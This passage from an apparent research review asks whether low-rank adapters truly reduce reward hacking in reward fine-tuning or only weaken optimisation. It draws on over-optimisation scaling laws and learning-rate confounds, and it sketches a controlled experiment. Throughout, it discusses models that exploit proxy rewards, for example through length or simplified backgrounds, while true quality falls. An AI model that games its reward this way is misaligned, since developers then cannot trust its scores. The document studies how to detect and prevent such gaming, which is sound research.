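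| Adapters | GenEval | PickScore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 0.68 | 21.78 |
| PickScore only | 0.76 | 23.36 |
| 40% GenEval, 60% PickScore | 0.83 | 22.74 |

The PickScore adapter raised GenEval, a reward it was not trained on, from 0.68 to 0.76. This gain is probably real, because the two rewards work so differently that they are less likely to share a flaw than PickScore and HPSv2 are. Scoring each adapter on the other's reward before mixing is an easy way to see what they share. In the mix, both scores are training rewards. The PickScore gain there fell to 60% of its full value. An adapter trained to render text correctly barely changed PickScore (21.80), which suggests that those two rewards have little in common.

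Unlike Rame and colleagues, *MapReduce LoRA* found weighted-sum training much worse than mixing adapters. With three rewards, the results of weighted-sum training stayed within a small region and PickScore improved little. Differences in the rewards' scales may be part of the reason. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) recommends training on several rewards together to reduce hacking, but found that a simple version learned slowly because the rewards had different scales and emphasised different visual features.

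Joint training may have an advantage over mixing when an exploit raises one reward and lowers another, because it can discourage the exploit from the start. A separately trained adapter learns the exploit at full strength, and mixing only dilutes it afterwards. The same paper found that rule-based rewards often led to missing or simplified backgrounds. Adding a preference score to the same run might penalise this before it became established.

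A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that compares a mix of adapters with each of those adapters alone at reduced scale, using a held-out reward. Such an experiment should also measure diversity, because a held-out score can rise while diversity falls. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), 30 steps of reward training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium raised the score from ImageReward, a held-out scorer, from 0.84 to 1.12 on one set of prompts, while a measure of diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179.

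Mixing may not restore that variety, because it produces one new model instead of alternating between the two originals. If one adapter always produces an oil painting of a cat facing left and the other always produces a photographic image of a cat facing right, the mixed model may produce only a single picture somewhere in between.

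## Separating a real safeguard from weaker optimisation

A low-rank or scaled-down adapter may reduce reward hacking only because it weakens optimisation. Training for fewer steps could do the same, so a real safeguard has to reduce hacking at a given level of reward.

### The shape of over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues found a formula for this curve. In their main experiments, they used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model on proxy reward models, then scored it with the "gold" reward model that stood in for people. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold reward closely followed

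R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

where R is the gain over the starting model. The constant a mostly sets the size of the early gains, and b sets how fast they shrink as the model moves away. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b and about the same a. The formula is only a fit to data, and it can't hold very close to the starting model, where its slope would be infinite.

The formula for picking the best of n responses is d(a − bd). Gao and colleagues chose it using data for n up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions for n up to 60,000.

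Gao and colleagues discuss two main sources of the shortfall in gold reward. One is noise. Some responses get high proxy scores by luck, so selecting for the proxy always selects some error, and the gold reward lags behind the proxy from the start. The other appears when responses no longer resemble the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They expect the second source to cause most of the decline, and so most of b.

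A rank limit probably can't reduce the noise, because it adds no information about which high scores are due to luck. It could lower b if it steered the model in directions where the reward model stays accurate, as a real safeguard would have to.

### Two runs on one curve

Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.3. The true reward then peaks at about d = 10.3, where ln d = (a − b)/b, with a gain of 3.1. Suppose also that a low-rank run stops at d = 6, that a full fine-tuning run reaches d = 25, and that the proxy reward rises by 1 for each unit of d. The last assumption is based on Gao and colleagues' finding that proxy scores eventually grew roughly linearly with d.

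| Point on the curve | d | KL divergence | Proxy gain | True gain | True gain if b were 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of low-rank run | 6 | 36 | 6 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Peak for b = 0.3 | 10.3 | 106 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| End of full fine-tuning run | 25 | 625 | 25 | 0.9 | 4.9 |

A developer who had saved the full fine-tuning checkpoint at d = 6 would have a model as good as the final low-rank one, since both have a true gain of 2.8. The low-rank run looks much safer when the final models are compared, because it ends with three times the true gain of full fine-tuning and its proxy overstates that gain by 3.2 instead of 24.1.

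The last column shows a real safeguard. Lowering b to 0.25 raises the true gain at all three distances and moves the peak to d = 20.1, where the gain is 5.0. No stopping point on the original curve gives a gain that high.

You also can't always tell from a single final score which side of the peak a run is on. A run that ended at d = 15.3 would have the same true gain as the low-rank run (2.8), but more training would make it worse, whereas the low-rank run would at first improve.

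### Why one matched comparison is not enough

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty affected the gold reward much like early stopping. But penalised models reached a higher proxy reward than unpenalised ones at the same divergence, so the proxy overstated their quality more.

This can make the penalty look like a safeguard. Suppose a penalised run has a proxy gain of 1.2d instead of d, but its true reward follows the same curve as a function of d. The penalised and unpenalised models are then equally good at equal divergence, and neither can exceed a true gain of 3.1. But at a proxy gain of 24, the penalised model is at d = 20 with a true gain of 2.0, while the unpenalised one is at d = 24 with 1.1, so the penalty seems to have nearly doubled the true gain.

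Comparing runs only at equal KL divergence can mislead. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than against KL divergence. An adapter that avoids drift that doesn't raise proxy reward would therefore look better at equal divergence, even if it hacked just as much at any given proxy reward.

A fair test should compare held-out reward at equal proxy reward, at equal divergence, and at its peak. The peak matters most to a developer who can stop training at the right time.

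Gao and colleagues observed that PPO's clipping, which slows the model's movement away from its recent versions, seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty did, though they don't know why. This suggests that restraints on a model can differ in more than strength. An adapter might also restrain a model in a way that an ordinary penalty doesn't, but someone would have to measure it.

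### What later work has confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fit about as well. So the rise and fall seem well established, but the exact shape of the curve is less certain.

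The same work gives a reason to doubt that limited capacity will prevent hacking. Smaller models, and models with a smaller divergence budget, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off curve but did not stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. If adapters behave like small models, a low rank could favour the simplest exploits.

Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. Gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for the 6-billion-parameter model as for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. This is a reason to doubt that capacity determines how much a model over-optimises, although they changed the size of the whole model, not the number of trainable weights.

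*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the amount of preference data to the formula. If people have made M comparisons between responses and the model may move by a divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward scales roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The idea comes from choosing the best of N random draws from a bell curve, which gains about √(2 ln N) standard deviations. A divergence of K allows selection among roughly e^K responses, but the selection is only good among responses that the comparisons cover. Beyond that point, more divergence adds no true reward.

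The exact upper bound is

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The largest dataset in the experiments had 300,000 comparisons spread over 1,000 prompts. If each response suits only one prompt, p is 0.001 and the limit on useful divergence is about 6.4 nats. Raising that limit by one nat takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

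The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward, whether the model picked the best of n responses or reweighted them according to the proxy. Neither procedure trains any weights, so these results don't show whether the formula holds for adapters or full fine-tuning.

The bound applies to any model that has learned about the true reward only through the comparisons. In this theory, no adapter can raise the bound, though one might help badly run training get closer to it. The theory assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent. In practice, similar responses tend to have similar rewards, and one type of update might generalise from them better than another.

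### How the multiplier changes the size of a step

Comparing ranks fairly requires knowing whether a higher rank also means larger steps. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) worked this out in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* for a single layer and a simplified version of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount, the learning rate η.

When A starts with random values and B with zeros, the first step changes each entry of B by η. The layer's output then changes by a sum of r contributions of similar size, times the training multiplier, so the first change is proportional to

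multiplier × r × η

Later, A changes as well, and the product of the two changes grows with η². As a result, the best learning rate falls only with the square root of multiplier × r. For an increase in rank from 4 to 256 at the same learning rate, the theory gives:

| Training multiplier | Size of first change | Best learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α/r, with α fixed | Same | Same |
| α/√r, with α fixed | 8 times as large | 2.8 times lower |
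| Constant, because α rises with r | 64 times as large | 8 times lower |

The last row describes the common habit of setting α to twice the rank. This always gives a multiplier of 2, so developers who do it have high-rank adapters that take much larger steps than their low-rank ones. If the high-rank adapters hack more, the cause may be the larger steps rather than the higher rank.

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on several models. With the α/r multiplier, the best learning rates for different ranks usually stayed within a factor of two, including when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with GRPO. In that experiment, learning rates that were too high or too low substantially reduced the final reward, and a poorly chosen rate could make training take two to four times as long.

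They also found a way to make adapters and full fine-tuning easier to compare. If A starts at zero, B starts with random values and the multiplier is 1, the best learning rate is about the same at every rank and close to the best rate for full fine-tuning. With the usual starting values and the α/r multiplier, the best learning rate for an adapter was more than ten times that for full fine-tuning, in line with Thinking Machines Lab's estimate.

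### Adapters that may only have learned less

Sun and colleagues trained a rank-8 adapter with α set to 64, and report that using the default α of 1 instead lowers the win rate by about 6 points. This change reduces the multiplier from 8 to 0.125 at the same rank. PPO had raised the win rate by only about 10 points over the supervised checkpoint, so the smaller multiplier removed more than half of the gain.

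The choice of penalty mattered less. With α at 64, win rates ranged from 46.7 with the standard KL penalty to 49.8 with a penalty based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. If Sun and colleagues had kept α at 1, they might have seen the adapter drift very little and concluded that its low rank was a strong regulariser.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports results in which weaker optimisation could be mistaken for a safeguard. It trained a language model on rewards from two single judges and from an ensemble, giving full fine-tuning and a rank-32 adapter the same compute budget. On 1,000 test prompts, full fine-tuning scored 0.296 and 0.317 with the single judges and 0.330 with the ensemble. The adapter scored 0.295 with all three. Its responses were also two to four times shorter, which the paper calls useful when a model tends to exploit length.

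The shorter responses may not mean less hacking, because the identical scores suggest that the adapter hadn't learned enough for the quality of the reward to matter. *Judging the Judges* attributes this to the adapter's limited capacity. Too low a learning rate for the adapter could have had the same effect and seems at least as likely, since Thinking Machines Lab found that even rank one had enough capacity for reinforcement learning. To show that the adapter keeps the model from exploiting length, someone would have to train it until its reward matched that of full fine-tuning and then compare response lengths.

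A smaller change to the weights is similarly hard to interpret. In one reinforcement learning comparison, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that the overall length of an adapter's weight update was about a seventh of that from full fine-tuning. Shrinking the full fine-tuning update to the same length would show whether the adapter's advantage comes only from making a smaller change. Full fine-tuning also changed the layers that convert between tokens and vectors, which the adapter left untouched. A comparison of ranks should therefore train the same layers with every method.

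### Fixed settings in the Rottman experiments

Rottman and colleagues used one learning rate throughout because preliminary runs reached a stable reward with it in 300 steps. Full fine-tuning usually needs a much lower rate than an adapter does, so its updates may have been too large.

Steps ten times too large could be enough to explain the results. KL divergence grows with the square of a small update's size, so such steps could raise it up to 100-fold, and the measured divergence was only about ten times the adapter's.

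The unreported α could also explain the tenfold difference in divergence between low and high ranks. Between ranks 16 and 64, a constant multiplier would make the first change to the weights four times as large and could raise the divergence 16-fold. A multiplier of α/√r would double the change and could raise the divergence fourfold. A multiplier of α/r would rule out this explanation and make rank itself a more likely cause.

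The adapter appears to have a better curve than full fine-tuning on Rottman and colleagues' graph of reward against KL divergence, but a badly tuned run doesn't show the best that full fine-tuning can do.

### Partial evidence from DRaFT

Clark and colleagues' comparison of scaled adapters with early checkpoints is closer to a fair test. If scaling were only another way of stopping early, both should have done about equally well on the held-out reward, but the scaled adapters did better.

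A plausible reason for the difference is that early checkpoints lie on the path that training took, while scaled models lie on the straight line between the base model and the end of that path. If training changes direction, the two routes pass through different models, and a scaled model benefits from the later steps even when its update is small.

This comparison is some evidence that scaling raises the curve, though the learning-rate schedule and PickScore's similarity to HPSv2 weaken it. It is not evidence that a low rank helps, because every model used the same type of adapter. Lin and colleagues got a similar benefit by scaling the updates of fully fine-tuned models, which suggests that scaling works without a low rank.

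### Experiments that vary rank and measure hacking

A brief search of preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares several adapter ranks with full fine-tuning, tunes the learning rate for each, and measures held-out reward at equal proxy reward and equal KL divergence. Three studies come close in different ways.

In Gernitis's runs with the exploitable reward, accuracy peaked between 46% and 51% at every rank and in full fine-tuning. A real safeguard should raise the peak, so this narrow range suggests that rank made little difference to the best model available from each run. But the exploit was so easy to find that these runs can't rule out a benefit from low rank when the reward's flaws are subtler.

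*Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) varied the rank in direct reward fine-tuning of SANA-Sprint, an image generator that needs only a few steps. It scored the results on GenEval:

| Adapter rank | GenEval score with one sampling step |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 0.68 |
| 128 | 0.67 |

The lowest rank had the worst GenEval score, but it should have had the best if low ranks protected quality in this setting. Fine-tuning also lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.66 with two sampling steps and from 0.73 to 0.62 with four, which the paper attributes to overfitting to the reward. We can't tell from GenEval scores alone whether rank 8 had hacked more or had learned less of what GenEval measures. We would also need the proxy reward at each rank.

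*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) measured both proxy and true reward while varying a different kind of rank, the number of trusted directions to which each update is restricted. A clean training run supplies this small set of directions. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward rose to nearly 0.9, the level the paper associates with hacking, within about 50 steps. With five or ten trusted directions, training avoided hacking for 200 steps, and with one, the proxy reward stayed below the hacking level for 400 steps.

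The peak true reward was 0.522 with one direction, 0.530 with five and 0.541 with ten. Using fewer directions delayed hacking for longer but also slightly limited useful learning, much as weaker optimisation would. The method also kept true reward higher than ordinary training did, where true reward collapsed after an early improvement.

These results may depend more on which directions the method allows than on how many. Training chooses an ordinary adapter's directions without restricting them to trusted ones. If the exploit raises the proxy fastest, even a rank-one adapter can use its only direction for the exploit.

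### An experiment that could settle the question

The judge and answer checker that Ackermann and colleagues used on GSM8K would make a good test. The judge's score would be the proxy reward, and the checker would measure true accuracy with little compute and without a second learned scorer that may share the judge's flaws.

An experimenter could train the same layers of the same model with full fine-tuning and with adapters of rank 1, 8, 64 and 256. Each method would need its own sweep of learning rates, and the adapters would use the standard α/r multiplier with a fixed α. At least the full fine-tuning runs should continue until true accuracy clearly falls. The adapter runs should continue until they match the judge scores of the full fine-tuning runs or stop improving.

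A good rule is to choose the learning rate that reaches a moderate judge score in the fewest steps, before hacking starts. Choosing the rate with the highest final judge score would favour runs that hack, and choosing the one with the highest final accuracy would mean that accuracy was no longer a held-out measure.

*Understanding LoRA Rank Trade-offs in Diffusion Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) objects to tuning each rank separately, because the comparison then mixes the effect of rank with the effect of tuning. The objection is fair for a developer who plans to use one recipe at every rank. But using one recipe is the wrong way to find out whether a low rank itself protects against reward hacking, because the recipe may suit one rank and fail at another. Kazakov and Javat, for example, used a single recipe that worked at low ranks and failed at rank 128. Publishing results for every learning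 rate would answer both questions.

Comparing methods requires several seeds for each. If every method varied between seeds as much as Kazakov and Javat's full fine-tuning runs did, a comparison with three seeds per method could reliably detect only differences larger than about 10 points.

At regular checkpoints, the experimenter would record the judge score, true accuracy and KL divergence, then compare accuracy at equal judge scores, at equal divergence and at each method's peak. Four controls would help to separate rank from other causes:

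- **Early stopping:** short full fine-tuning runs, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule.
- **Weight decay:** full fine-tuning with a pull towards the base weights instead of towards zero, and adapters with and without decay on B and A.
- **Scaled full updates:** the full fine-tuning update multiplied by several values of s, including one that matches the adapter's divergence.
- **Truncated full updates:** the full update reduced after training to its r strongest directions, which limits the rank without changing how the model trained.

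The possible results would have different explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Low ranks have higher accuracy in both matched comparisons and a higher peak, and no control matches them | A low rank is a real safeguard |
| All methods follow the same curve, but low ranks move along it more slowly | A low rank only weakens optimisation |
| Low ranks beat ordinary full fine-tuning, but scaled or decayed full updates do equally well | The size of the update matters, not its rank |
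| Low ranks do better at equal divergence but not at equal judge scores | Adapters drift less without hacking less |
| Low ranks never reach the judge scores at which full fine-tuning hacks | The adapters cannot learn enough, or training has failed |

If a low-rank adapter can't reach a high judge score at any learning rate, it sets a real limit on optimisation that more training won't remove. A follow-up would then need to check where that limit lies, because it helps only if it is near or above the point where accuracy peaks. A lower limit would also block useful learning.

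A similar experiment on image generators should use both reinforcement learning and direct reward backpropagation, because a rank limit might restrict direct backpropagation more than reinforcement learning. It would also need human judgement as the held-out reward and a separate measure of diversity.

### The case for a cheap brake

Even if a low rank only slows optimisation, it may still be useful. Many developers already use adapters to save memory, so they get the slowdown without extra effort. Early stopping, by contrast, requires a held-out signal for when to stop, and some developers have no such signal or rarely check it.

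In the worked example, stopping too early also loses less of the best possible gain than stopping too late. The run that ends at d = 6 loses about 10%, while the one that ends at d = 25 loses 72%. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is should prefer to stop short of it, and a slow method with a fixed number of steps is more likely to do so.

Limiting the adapter adds little for a developer who checks a held-out reward. In the example, the true gain stays near its peak, at about 3.0 or higher, between d = 8 and d = 13, so a few saved checkpoints from full fine-tuning would probably include one in that range.

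Longer training also overcomes the adapter's slowing effect. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. At that pace, a run that reached d = 6 after 600 steps would pass the peak in true reward at about 1,030 steps and reach d = 25 at 2,500. A higher learning rate or multiplier would bring it to both points sooner. Anyone with the model can also get around the rank limit by merging a finished adapter into the base weights and training a new one on top, since each round can add another r directions.
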